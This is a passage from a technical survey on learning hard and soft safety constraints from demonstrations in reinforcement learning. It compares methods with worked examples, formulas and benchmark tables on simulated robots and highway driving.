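All three routes start at the walker's front door. The demonstrations raise φ at the door and the policy's trips lower it. If both pass the door equally often, these changes cancel and the network learns nothing about the door, even though it is certainly permitted. If the policy lingers there, φ falls overall. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can't make this mistake, because it never forbids a place that appears in a demonstration.

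*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) attributes slow training and the network's tendency to forbid safe states partly to these conflicting labels. When Peng and Billard ran Malik's method on a simulated robot arm that had to avoid an obstacle, the network forbade some states that the demonstrations had passed through.

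Training can also undo what the network learned about A. Once the policy avoids A, its new trajectories contain no evidence about A. Later updates meant to correct the network elsewhere can let φ drift back up at A, and the policy then returns there.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities together can also make a long run look almost certainly forbidden when each step is very likely permitted. If the network gives each step a 99 percent probability of being permitted, the product over the 1,000 steps of a half-cheetah run is about 0.00004. Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that this strictness can make agents very conservative. They also describe the opposite failure, in which a trajectory through doubtful states, with φ around 0.5, looks attractive because it earns so much reward.

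*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares the true and inferred constraints side by side on four 7-by-7 grids. Malik's method learned policies that matched the expert's well, but in most settings the inferred constraint covered more cells than the true one, and the sparsity term did little to prevent this.

### Labelling only the clear cases

Peng and Billard avoid treating everything the policy does as a violation by using positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier when some examples are labelled positive and the rest have no label. They treat the demonstrated states as positive, meaning permitted, and the policy's states as unlabelled, since a trajectory that breaks the constraint also passes through many harmless states.

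Their method first keeps only the policy trajectories that earn sufficiently more reward than the demonstration from the same starting point. It measures how far each state on these trajectories is from the nearest demonstrated states, and treats a state as reliably forbidden only if that distance exceeds a threshold. It then adds the state on each trajectory that lies closest to this group, to bring the boundary nearer to the demonstrations. Finally, it trains an ordinary classifier on the demonstrated states and the reliably forbidden ones. The front door gets no negative label, because the demonstrations pass through it. The method also stores all the forbidden states from earlier rounds so that the network doesn't forget them.

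In one test, the robot arm had to respect the demonstrator's chosen speed limits, which differed by direction. After 30 demonstrations, the arm broke the limits on 3.5 percent of its steps, compared with 28.1 percent under Malik's method. In another test, the arm had to reach a target without hitting tall cylinders, and only about 0.5 percent of its steps were unsafe. But the inferred constraint was much too large. It covered 94 percent of the truly forbidden space, but only 48 percent of the space it covered was forbidden.

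The distance threshold largely determines this balance. A threshold of zero would forbid nearly everything the demonstrator hadn't visited, while a large one would allow real hazards. Peng and Billard accept that a user has to set it based on a belief about the size of the forbidden region. For the half-cheetah, they guessed that about 80 percent of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were forbidden and derived the threshold from that. The method thus avoids conflicting labels by relying on an assumption that can't be tested with the demonstrations.

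### How often the agents break the true constraint

The benchmark compares four methods on five simulated robots and a highway simulator. Each robot must stay on one side of a line, although it could earn more reward by crossing it. On the highway, a car must either stay below 40 m/s or keep at least 20 metres from other cars. The traffic comes from 3,041 recorded scenes on German motorways. The demonstrations come from trained agents that know the constraint, because nobody knows exactly which limits the recorded drivers respected. The benchmark excludes every demonstration with a violation, so the demonstrators' violation rate is zero.

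Besides Malik's method, the comparison includes a plain classifier that separates the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and a method that adds log φ to the reward as a penalty. The fourth method is *variational* and learns a distribution over φ(s,a) instead of a single value. For each state and action, its network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution, which is a distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1. The narrower the distribution, the more certain the estimate. During training, a penalty for moving away from a chosen starting distribution replaces the sparsity term.

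The table shows the percentage of test runs in which the trained agent broke the true constraint.

| Task | Malik and colleagues | Classifier | Reward penalty | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 40 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 73 | 58 | 100 | 39 |
| Walker | 19 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 88 | 84 | 42 | 59 |
| Highway, speed | 31 | 33 | 14 | 24 |
| Highway, distance | 41 | 33 | 19 | 31 |

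The variational method broke the constraint less often than Malik's method on six of the seven tasks. The benchmark paper attributes this to caution, since the agent has to satisfy every constraint drawn from the distribution. The reward penalty had the lowest violation rates on the highway, but its cars left the road far more often than those of the other methods. No method was safe on every task, even though the demonstrations contained no violations. The pendulum is probably so difficult because the highest-reward area is next to the forbidden region. The permitted part of that area is only 0.005 units wide, so the agent has to know the boundary very precisely.

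The highway limits are looser than a careful driver's because they were chosen to make the test workable. At 30 m/s, a typical speed in the recordings, the recommended two-second gap is 60 metres. With a 60-metre limit, even an agent given the constraint kept leaving the road to maintain the gap. Stricter speed limits failed too, because many recorded cars were already going faster than 35 m/s when the scene began. Imposing the speed and distance limits together left the violation rates about the same but reduced the reward considerably.

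### Choosing how cautious to be

A distribution over φ lets a designer choose how cautious the constraint should be, but the variational method doesn't offer this choice. Subramanian and colleagues add it. They interpret φ(τ) as the share of people who would judge a trajectory safe, and ask the designer for a confidence level κ, such as 90 percent. The method then uses the value φ* that the true share reaches or exceeds with that confidence:

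$$P\big(\phi(\tau)\ge\phi^*(\tau)\big)\ge\kappa$$

This makes φ* the (1 − κ) quantile of the Beta distribution. Suppose the evidence about a trajectory gives a Beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1, which has a mean of 0.9. At 90 percent confidence, φ* is 0.77. With ten times as much evidence and the same mean, the parameters are 90 and 10, and φ* rises to about 0.86. The constraint is strict when there are few demonstrations and loosens as more arrive. If the agent earns too little reward at the chosen confidence, the designer knows to collect more demonstrations.

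Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on noisy versions of the benchmark's robots. At 70 percent confidence, the violation rate fell below 30 percent for every robot except the pendulum. For the walker, they set the confidence to 80 percent and gave the method 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations. The violation rate ended below 20 percent each time, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. With a fixed set of demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30 to 90 percent lowered both the violation rate and the reward.

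These violation rates and the chosen confidence measure different things, although the paper presents them as agreeing. The confidence is the probability that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one. The violation rate also depends on how much the agent gains by breaking the true constraint where the inferred one is too loose. An agent with a slightly loose constraint might break the true one on every run or on none. The confidence is also only as reliable as the distribution the network has learned.

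### Constraints that people can read

None of these networks produces a rule that a safety engineer can check. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) instead uses a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, such as whether the speed is above 40 m/s. A one-class tree needs only examples of safe behaviour. It can be written as a logical formula, and an agent then learns its policy by ordinary constrained reinforcement learning with that formula as the constraint.

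An engineer can remove an inferred condition that makes no sense, such as a ban on a lane that the demonstrators happened not to use. A method trained only on safe behaviour may still infer such conditions, because it has to place the constraint boundary somewhere around that behaviour.

### Learning from people at a keyboard

In February 2026, Papadopoulos and Vouros published SafeQIL, a form of Q-learning that doesn't infer an explicit constraint. In Q-learning, an agent learns the action values Q(s,a) from experience. SafeQIL adds a second network that estimates the probability that a state is one of the demonstrated ones. The agent collects the task reward in familiar states and gets a penalty in unfamiliar ones, which grows as the state becomes less familiar. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing actions in an unfamiliar state more highly than the demonstrator's action in the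 most similar demonstrated state. The agent can earn reward again after it returns to familiar states, so one unfamiliar state doesn't rule out the whole trajectory.

In this study, human demonstrators recorded 40 runs of each task by steering a simulated robot from a keyboard, without incurring any cost. The tasks were reaching a goal among hazards, circling within a boundary, pressing the right button and pushing an object to a target. The table gives the average reward per run, then the average cost. For Malik's method, the results are from the lower-cost of two training set-ups.

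| Task | SafeQIL | Variational | Malik and colleagues | No constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | −0.5 / 42.8 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 8.2 / 34.1 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Button | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −15.8 / 145.9 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 1.2 / 178.8 | 1.5 / 245.4 | 7.5 / 0 |

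SafeQIL cut the cost by 30 to 93 percent compared with an agent that ignored safety. The variational method did better on the circle task, but on the goal task it incurred more cost than the agent that ignored safety. None of the methods came close to the human's zero cost on all four tasks.

On three of the tasks, the human also got a higher reward than SafeQIL, so a trade-off for higher reward doesn't explain SafeQIL's remaining cost. In the pushing task, the human's reward was five times that of the unconstrained agent. Some of the gap between SafeQIL and the human must therefore come from a lack of skill at the task, which a better constraint wouldn't fix. The results also varied widely between training runs. On the button task, SafeQIL's cost averaged 70 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 73.

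Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two tasks with two, four and eight times as many demonstrations. They report that performance generally got worse, but the figures don't worsen uniformly. SafeQIL's average cost on the goal task was 30 with twice the data and 44 with eight times as much, while on the pushing task it peaked at 100 with four times the data. They suggest that people's habits change between recording sessions, so the data contain different actions for almost the same situation.

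### Using the fact that the demonstrator could not do better

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, from October 2026, combines the invented violations described earlier with a second source of evidence, the mathematical conditions that any constrained optimum must meet. Write the constraint as g(s,a) ≤ 0. Leaving out the terms for how the system moves, the conditions at each step are

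$$\nabla r(s,a)=\lambda\,\nabla g(s,a),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\,g(s,a)=0$$

Suppose a driver wants to arrive as soon as possible but holds exactly 100 km/h on an empty road. Going faster would still increase the reward, so the left side of the first equation isn't zero, and λ can't be zero either. The last condition then requires g = 0, which means 100 km/h is the highest permitted speed. A demonstration can therefore locate a constraint's boundary even if the driver never crosses it.

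When only one number in the constraint is unknown, the conditions alone can be enough to estimate it. Using one demonstration and a learned model of the motion, the method placed the half-cheetah's line at −2.98, when the true position was −3. It placed the same line at −2.05 for the ant, whose demonstration fitted the conditions less well.

A neural network needs both kinds of evidence, the invented violations and the optimality conditions. Zhang, Chou and Chiu, who developed the method, tested each kind separately on five simulated robots, using recorded moves of which 26 to 77 percent were truly permitted. A network trained only on the invented violations ranked states well but rejected every move. One trained only on the optimality conditions accepted too many moves for four of the five robots. The share of accepted moves was off by an average of 53 percentage points with only the violations,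 23 with only the optimality conditions, and 12 with both.

For each robot, at least 92 percent of the invented trajectories that the method selected as violations did break the true constraint at some point. For the half-cheetah, none broke it at the first step and 83 percent did at the last, because a change in the motors takes time to move the robot across the constraint boundary. The method therefore has to simulate many steps ahead, which makes it more dependent on its learned model of the motion.

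Agents trained with the inferred constraints still broke the true ones. The average number of violating steps per 1,000-step run was 2.8 for an ant with a speed limit, 15 for an ant with limits on its joint speeds, 18 for a hopper, 54 for the half-cheetah and 74 for a walker with a speed limit. These averages are 35 to 97 percent lower than those of ICSDICE, the earlier method from the maze comparison. The new method infers the constraint without unsafe data, but the agents in these tests learned their policies partly from the possibly unsafe recordings that ICSDICE uses, filtered by the inferred constraint.

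Some violations come from poor control rather than a wrong constraint. In the four simulated mazes, a planner with the true map spent up to 6 percent of its steps in forbidden areas, because the controller that followed the planned route cut corners. With the inferred maps, the figure was between 4 and 9 percent. The difference between the maps was clearest in the maze with a round obstacle, where the planner with the true map never entered the forbidden region and the planner with the inferred map spent 8 percent of its steps inside it.

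## Inferring soft constraints

A single deliberate visit to a state rules out a hard constraint on it but not a soft one, which only limits or penalizes such visits. To infer a soft constraint, an observer has to compare how often the person visits the state with how often they would visit it if they were pursuing the reward alone.

Suppose the observer records ten trips in the three-route example: one through A, two through B and seven along the third route. Hard constraints on A and on B each have a likelihood of zero because the person went through both places. The only remaining explanation is that both are allowed, but a noisily rational person would then go through A on about 6.7 of the ten trips.

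Penalties fit much better. If going through A costs an extra w_A and going through B an extra w_B, the noisily rational model with β = 1 gives

$$P(A)=\frac{e^{-2-w_A}}{Z},\qquad P(B)=\frac{e^{-3-w_B}}{Z},\qquad P(\text{third})=\frac{e^{-4}}{Z}$$

The likelihood is highest when these probabilities equal the observed shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The person takes the third route seven times as often as the route through A, so w_A = 2 + ln 7 ≈ 3.95. They take the third route 3.5 times as often as the route through B, so w_B = 1 + ln 3.5 ≈ 2.25. In each sum, the first term offsets the extra reward of the route through A or B, and the logarithm accounts for how strongly the person still prefers the third route.

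Someone who avoided only A would switch mostly to B and go there on seven trips in ten. The observer has to compare the person's visits to B, two trips in ten, with that figure. This is why B has a penalty even though someone with no constraint would go there about as often as this person did (2.4 trips in ten).

These estimates are rough. With ten trips, the standard error of w_A is about 1.1. A person who goes through A on 10 percent of trips has about a 35 percent chance of avoiding it on all ten recorded trips. In that case the best-fitting penalty is infinite, so the soft constraint looks like a hard one. The estimate also depends on how rational the observer assumes the person is. In general w_A = 2 + (ln 7)/β, which is 5.9 for β = 0.5 and approaches 2 for a nearly perfect optimiser.

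Budgets explain the same ten trips equally well. The noisily rational model describes someone who maximises expected reward plus the randomness (entropy) of their choices. If their expected visits per trip are limited to 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, their best policy has exactly the probabilities above, and the budgets' Lagrange multipliers are 3.95 and 2.25. Observing more trips of the same kind can't distinguish the penalties from the budgets, because both explanations give every possible record the same probability.

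### Penalties that match the observed frequencies

Glazier and colleagues built a general method on this calculation in 2021 and called it MESC-IRL, for maximum-entropy inverse soft-constraint inverse reinforcement learning. They developed it further in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022). The method attaches a penalty to each feature of a situation, such as a place, an action or the colour of the ground, and subtracts the penalties from the known reward. It then repeatedly adjusts each penalty in proportion to

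$$\text{predicted visits}-\text{observed visits}$$

In the three-route example, the first adjustment is 0.67 − 0.1 = 0.57 for A and only 0.24 − 0.2 = 0.04 for B. As the penalty at A grows, the model predicts more trips through B, so the penalty at B rises too. The adjustments stop when the predicted and observed frequencies agree.

To compare the results with hard constraints, Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty w into a probability that the feature is forbidden:

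$$\zeta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w-\sigma)/\sigma}}$$

Here σ is a pooled standard deviation of the rewards before and after subtracting the penalties. The resulting percentage is more of a score than a probability, since a feature with no penalty gets 27 percent. A large penalty elsewhere also raises σ, which lowers the score of a mild constraint.

On Scobee and Sastry's grid with hard constraints, the method worked best when it treated everything with a score of at least 0.6 as forbidden. At that threshold, it matched the demonstrations about as well as the greedy algorithm without producing more false constraints. With a threshold above 0.7, it produced fewer false constraints but predicted the behaviour less well because it missed too many real constraints.

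Glazier and colleagues tested soft-constraint inference on random grids in which one action in ten misfired. With up to 100 demonstrations per grid, the method almost never added a constraint that wasn't there. The tests show that the method can find constraints, but every true penalty was 50, so they don't show whether it can distinguish mild constraints from severe ones. Few detours on a 9-by-9 grid are long enough that accepting a penalty of 50 would be better, so most violations in the demonstrations were probably accidents rather than deliberate trade-offs.

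The 2021 paper also examines how an agent should trade off the task against the inferred constraints to behave like a person. The agent first computes one policy for the task alone and another for the task with penalties. It can then combine them by averaging their probabilities for each action, or by using *multi-alternative decision field theory*, a psychological model of deliberation. In this model, attention switches at random between the two policies, and support for each action builds up over several rounds until the agent chooses one.

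The weighted average and the deliberation model differ when one option is a compromise. Suppose the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the constrained policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. People tend to pick the middle action in such cases. The deliberation model can make it the most likely choice, but a weighted average can't, because it always gives the middle action 1/3 and at least one of the others 1/3 or more.

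On 100 random grids, agents using the deliberation model reached the goal in fewer steps and violated fewer constraints than agents using the weighted average. This provides little evidence about whether they act like people, because simulated optimal agents supplied all the demonstrations and experiments with human decision makers were still only planned. The claim to human-like behaviour rests on earlier psychological research into the deliberation model.

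### Fitting a cost function to a budget

Gaurav and colleagues infer a cost function for a constraint with a budget. Their method builds up a collection of policies, Π, by alternating between two steps:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while its expected cost stays within the budget ε, and add it to the collection.
2. Change the cost function so that even the cheapest policy in the collection costs as much as possible, while the demonstrator's average cost stays within ε.

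If J^π(c) is the expected discounted cost of policy π and π_E is the demonstrator's policy, the second step is

$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ J^{\pi}(c)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad J^{\pi_E}(c)\le\varepsilon$$

A simpler example has only the route through A and the third route, a person who goes through A on one trip in ten, and a budget of 1. The first policy is unconstrained and always goes through A. The second step then raises the cost of A to 10, the highest value that keeps the person's average cost within the budget (0.1 × 10 = 1). The next policy can go through A on only one trip in ten, so it behaves like the person and the search ends.

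With a budget of 0.1, the same steps would give A a cost of 1 and lead to the same behaviour. Multiplying the cost and the budget by the same number never changes which policies are allowed, so Gaurav and colleagues fix the budget in advance and learn only the cost. They note that fixing the budget is harmless only if the cost can take any value. Their network's output is limited to between 0 and 1, so in practice the budget matters. When they raised it from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 on two grids, the network gave more states and actions a high cost, and the inferred constraint became less accurate.

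They proved that the two steps produce a policy that behaves like the demonstrator, as long as no other policy earns the same expected reward. The full three-route example breaks this condition, because the person's average reward over the ten trips is −3.6, and someone who went through A on two trips in ten and never through B would earn the same.

The version they tested doesn't have the guarantee anyway. It replaces the lowest-cost policy in the second step with a weighted mixture of all the policies so far. The weights favour trajectories unlike the demonstrator's, to ease the front-door problem from Malik's method, but the weighting brought only a minor improvement.

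The table compares this method with Malik's, which infers hard constraints. Constraint error is the mean squared difference between the true and inferred constraints, and behaviour gap measures how much the agent's visits differ from the demonstrator's. Lower is better for both. In the two cart-pole tasks, a cart must balance a pole while staying in the permitted part of its track.

| Task | Constraint error, Gaurav | Constraint error, Malik | Behaviour gap, Gaurav | Behaviour gap, Malik |
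|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 1.73 |
| Grid B | 0.04 | 0.21 | 1.26 | 2.15 |
| Cart-pole, move right | 0.02 | 0.21 | 1.63 | 12.32 |
| Cart-pole, middle | 0.08 | 0.27 | 3.04 | 13.21 |
| Ant | 0.07 | 0.41 | 6.84 | 9.50 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.05 | 0.35 | 10.16 | 7.50 |

The half-cheetah result shows that a more accurate constraint doesn't always produce more faithful behaviour, since the agent also has to learn a good policy under that constraint. On grid A, a little randomness reduced the constraint error because the agents saw more of the grid. The error fell from 0.08 to 0.02 when one move in ten slipped, but was back at 0.08 when half did.

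Gaurav and colleagues also used about 100 recorded trajectories from German motorways. The inferred constraint required a distance of 60 to 80 metres to the car in front at 20 m/s and 125 to 150 metres at 40 m/s, or roughly three to four seconds at either speed. The drivers' true limit is unknown, so the constraint can only be checked by whether it assigns a low cost to their own behaviour. This method put fewer of their recorded states in the high-cost region than the two alternatives did. But the inferred gap is well above the recommended two seconds. Drivers in light traffic often keep a long distance without regarding a shorter one as unsafe, and the method may have inferred the constraint from that habit.

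In recordings of lane changes, the method heavily penalized moving away from the target lane, except close to it, where it allowed movement in either direction. This is plausible, but a driver who only wanted to finish the lane change would drive the same way, so it is hard to tell how much of the result reflects a safety constraint and how much reflects the task.

### How bad each violation is

How often people commit a violation is only indirect evidence of how serious it is. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) instead ask a person to sort demonstrations into ranked groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The usual way to learn from such rankings is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring one trajectory to another depends on the difference between their scores.

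That model is good at learning the order but poor at learning the distances. Once the gap between two scores is 5, the model is already more than 99 percent sure of the ranking, so widening the gap to 50 hardly improves the fit. A penalty of 20 and a penalty of 100 can explain the same ranking about equally well. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore subtract a margin m from the score of the preferred trajectory:

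$$P(\tau_i\succ\tau_j)=\frac{e^{\beta\bar R_i-m}}{e^{\beta\bar R_i-m}+e^{\beta\bar R_j}}$$

Here R̄ is the average reward per step, including penalties. If the two exponents differ by 3, the observed ranking has a probability of 95 percent without a margin but only 50 percent with a margin of 3, so the penalties have to grow to make the ranking likely.

The person also says roughly how the gaps between groups compare, and the method tries different margins until the groups' average rewards match that comparison. For each feature, the method infers a penalty and a yes-or-no variable for whether the feature is constrained. It makes small random changes to these values and mostly keeps those that raise the likelihood.

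In one test, a simulated point had to reach a target without crossing two regions, which carried true penalties of 10 and 100. Given 60 demonstrations in each of three groups (good, bad and very bad), the method identified both regions as constraints. Its penalty estimates improved considerably when the input also specified that the gap between bad and very bad was about four times the gap between good and bad. Much of the information about severity therefore comes from the person's estimate of these gaps rather than from the demonstrations, so a wrong estimate will produce wrong penalties.

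Papadimitriou and Brown also compared their method with Gaurav's on two simulated robots that had to stay behind a line. Their method estimated the line's position with a mean squared error of 0.07 for the half-cheetah and 0.20 for the ant, compared with 70 and 103 for Gaurav's, which tended to place the line near the robots' starting point. Their method was also six to seven times faster because it doesn't train a new policy at each step. However, it received 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, while Gaurav's received 200 that were all treated as good, although some crossed the line. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of labelled bad examples than of the relative merits of the two algorithms.

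### Rare disasters behind an average

Liu and colleagues point out that a limit on the expected cost permits visits to states whose cost is far above the budget, as long as those visits are unlikely enough. For example, a budget of 1 per trip allows a driver who incurs a cost of 1 on every trip, perhaps by brushing the kerb. It also allows a driver who incurs no cost on 99 trips and a cost of 100 on the next, because both drivers average 1 per trip.

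A chance constraint on the whole trip instead limits how often its total cost C may exceed some level ℓ:

$$P(C>\ell)\le\delta$$

With ℓ = 10 and δ = 0.005, the first driver passes and the second fails. A chance constraint and a budget are equivalent if a trip can contain at most one violation and all violations are equally bad, as with a single visit to A. They differ when violations vary in severity or add up over a trip. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) defines its chance constraint without discounting, because in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one.

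A chance constraint doesn't account for how bad the rare cases are. With δ = 0.02, the second driver would pass even if the one bad trip had a cost of a million. A third option is to limit the *conditional value at risk*, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes as the expected loss in the worst α percent of cases. For the worst 1 percent of trips, this value is 1 for the first driver and 100 for the second.

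Researchers also use the term "chance constraint" for other quantities. McPherson and colleagues limit the risk of each move, and a limit of 1 percent allows a 63 percent chance of at least one bad outcome in 100 moves. They suggest that human experts may misjudge small probabilities, in which case the inferred limit would partly reflect the misjudgement. In *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2021), the probability measures the learner's uncertainty about where the constraint lies, and the demonstrators may tolerate no violations at all.

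Rare violations are hard to learn from demonstrations. If the observer sees ten trips by the second driver, there is about a 90 percent chance that none will contain a violation, in which case the observer will conclude that the driver is perfectly safe. The observer would need to see about 300 trips without a violation to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent.

The same scarcity makes it difficult to train an agent to respect a strict chance constraint, even when the designer knows the cost. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid counting rare violations by using the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost. For any distribution with μ below ℓ, Cantelli's inequality guarantees that

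$$P(C\ge\ell)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\ell-\mu)^2}$$

The first driver's cost never varies, so the bound is zero. The second driver's variance is 99, which gives a bound of 55 percent for ℓ = 10, although the true probability is 1 percent. An agent trained to keep this bound low will be safe, but it will also reject many policies that satisfy the chance constraint. In exchange, training is more stable. The method doesn't infer costs, so it can only enforce a limit that someone has already specified or inferred.

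In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) found that rare large costs also cause errors in methods that learn from comparisons. A robot that hits one obstacle is likely to hit more, so a few runs have very high costs. The Bradley–Terry model tends to learn a roughly symmetric spread of costs, which underestimates the average. An agent trained on those costs therefore goes over budget even though its estimated cost is within it.

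Li and colleagues' remedy also uses labels that mark each run as safe or unsafe. In the ordinary model, a learned cost above zero means unsafe. They require unsafe runs to score above a higher threshold, leaving a *dead zone* between safe and unsafe runs, which stretches the upper end of the learned costs. The table shows the trained agents' true average cost on three navigation tasks.

| Task | Budget | Plain Bradley–Terry | With dead zone |
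|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

On the goal task, the agent with the dead zone earned almost the same reward as an agent that knew the true costs (23.4 against 23.5). On the pushing task, it earned about a third less. A dead zone with a width of 1 worked well, but a width of 2 made the agents too cautious. During training, the method adjusts the width so that the share of runs it predicts to be unsafe matches the share that people label unsafe. It assumes that the labels contain no mistakes.

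A run is labeled unsafe if its cost exceeds the limit, but the constraint only requires the agent to keep its average cost within that limit. An agent that meets the constraint exactly may therefore exceed the limit on many runs, which the labelers would call unsafe. If they want every run, or nearly every run, to be acceptable, a chance constraint expresses that better.

### Tolerated violations and careless ones

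The person who went through A once and B twice may have been careless on those three trips rather than weighing costs, and both places may be strictly forbidden. The hard-constraint methods of Chou and colleagues and of Scobee and Sastry cannot account for this possibility because they assume that every demonstration is safe.

Soft constraints allow some violations, and Liu and colleagues recommend them partly because this accommodates sensor noise and bad luck. But if an observer counts a demonstrator's mistakes as permitted violations, the agent will use that allowance deliberately. A driver who accidentally drifts across a line once in a hundred trips would teach the agent that it may cross on purpose equally often, wherever that brings the most reward. Gaurav and colleagues expect a related problem with imperfect demonstrators, because their method would find a different constraint that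 makes the mistakes look optimal.

The ten trips can't establish whether the penalty model or carelessness better explains the violations. In the carelessness model, a person forgets the constraint on a fixed share of trips and then chooses as if it didn't exist. The best-fitting share is 33 percent, and with it this model also predicts three violations in ten trips. But it predicts more visits to A than to B, and the record shows the reverse, so the record is 2.8 times as likely under the penalty model as under the carelessness model. This is weak evidence for the penalty model, because it has two adjustable numbers and the carelessness model has only one.

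Changing the rewards would help distinguish a person who weighs penalties from a careless one. If roadworks lower the reward of the third route from −4 to −6, a person who weighs penalties of 3.95 and 2.25 will go through A or B on 76 percent of trips instead of 30 percent. A careless person will do so on about 33 percent, because the longer detour doesn't make them forget the constraint more often.

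A person with a budget would stay at 30 percent, so this test can't distinguish a budget from carelessness. To tell them apart, the observer needs trips of varying urgency. Someone with a budget saves violations for the trips on which they gain the most, whereas a careless person should commit them as often on leisurely trips as on urgent ones. This isn't conclusive, since people in a hurry also make more mistakes.

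Where actions can have unintended results, recording the chosen action as well as the result helps distinguish entering A by accident from choosing to go there. Demonstrators could also sort their own trips into groups, as Papadimitriou and Brown's method requires. They would put a trip through A among the bad ones if it was a mistake, but might not if they had a good enough reason to go there.

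## Using several tasks, and demonstrations whose reward is unknown

The person in the three-route example never goes through A or B, and each further walk along the third route makes it look more likely that both are forbidden. After two walks, the probability that B is forbidden was 93 percent. Suppose a second person leaves the same house under the same rules, but has a parcel to deliver at B. Nobody who respects a hard constraint on B would go there, so one recorded walk to B lowers that probability to zero and leaves A as the only place that could still be forbidden.

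The first person's detour around B now needs another explanation. With only A forbidden, a noisily rational person takes the third route 27 percent of the time, so one such walk is unremarkable. Ten such walks in a row would have a probability of about two in a million, and the observer should then doubt the assumed reward, or doubt that both people follow the same rules.

An over-cautious constraint does little harm on the task it was learned from, since it still permits what the demonstrator did, but it causes problems when the agent has to do something else. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that learned constraints tend to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do because the demonstrations cover too little of the environment. They therefore combine demonstrations of different tasks. For example, a kitchen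 robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or cleaning up, and people doing those two jobs use different parts of the kitchen, so their demonstrations together cover more of it.

An earlier paper, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), divides a person's reward into a part that stays the same across tasks and a part specific to each task. It gives an upper limit on the number of tasks in which an agent surprises the person by acting worse than they would have.

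### A game with one constraint and several policies

Kim and colleagues treat constraint inference as a game between two parts of a program. One part picks a cost function c, and the other trains a policy for each of the K tasks under that cost. The tasks have different known rewards r₁ to r_K, but the constraint and the way the world moves are the same. If π_k is the policy for task k and π_k^E is the demonstrator's, the game is

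$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K}\ \max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K\ge 0}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J^{\pi_k^E}(r_k-\lambda_k c)-J^{\pi_k}(r_k-\lambda_k c)\Big]$$

Here J is the expected total over a task of fixed length. The bracket measures how far the policy falls short of the demonstrator once both have paid for their costs. The policies are trained to shrink it, while the cost function is chosen to enlarge it, which means putting high costs where the policies go and the demonstrators don't. The program alternates between two steps:

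1. For each task, train a policy that earns as much reward as possible while its expected cost under the current c is at most zero.
2. Choose a new c that penalises all the policies trained so far as much as possible relative to the demonstrators. Consider only cost functions under which every demonstrator also has an expected cost of at most zero.

The extra tasks help through the condition in the second step. If costs can't be negative, the parcel delivery rules out any cost at B, so the program can't forbid B no matter how often the first task's policy goes there. But Kim and colleagues allow costs as low as −1, so a policy can offset a bad state by visiting states whose cost is negative. A budget of zero therefore doesn't make the constraint hard in their method.

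For a single task, they use the demonstrator's own expected cost as the budget. They prove that, after enough rounds of the game, at least one of the inferred constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and has a true expected cost at most slightly higher than the demonstrator's. The proof assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates and that each training run finds the best policy. The demonstrator need not be optimal, and the inferred constraint may differ from the true one.

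New tasks require more evidence. Recovering the whole boundary between safe and unsafe policies would take about as many demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, or 500 for a 10-by-10 grid with five actions. Each demonstrator would have to be optimal, use the full budget and behave in a way that no mixture of the others could reproduce. Kim and colleagues consider this unrealistic and give a statistical guarantee instead. If the training tasks and the new tasks come from the same distribution, enough training tasks ensure that the agent's cost and reward are close to the demonstrators' *on average over tasks*. The guarantee also requires that the demonstrators stay within the budget on average and that every candidate constraint permit at least one policy.

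The number of tasks required can be large. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but halving the tolerated error quadruples it. With 1,000 candidates, the formula in the proof requires about 2,100 tasks to estimate every candidate's average score to within a tenth of the task length with 95 percent confidence. The guarantee also holds only on average across tasks, so an agent could still be dangerous on a few unusual ones.

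### Ten tasks in a maze

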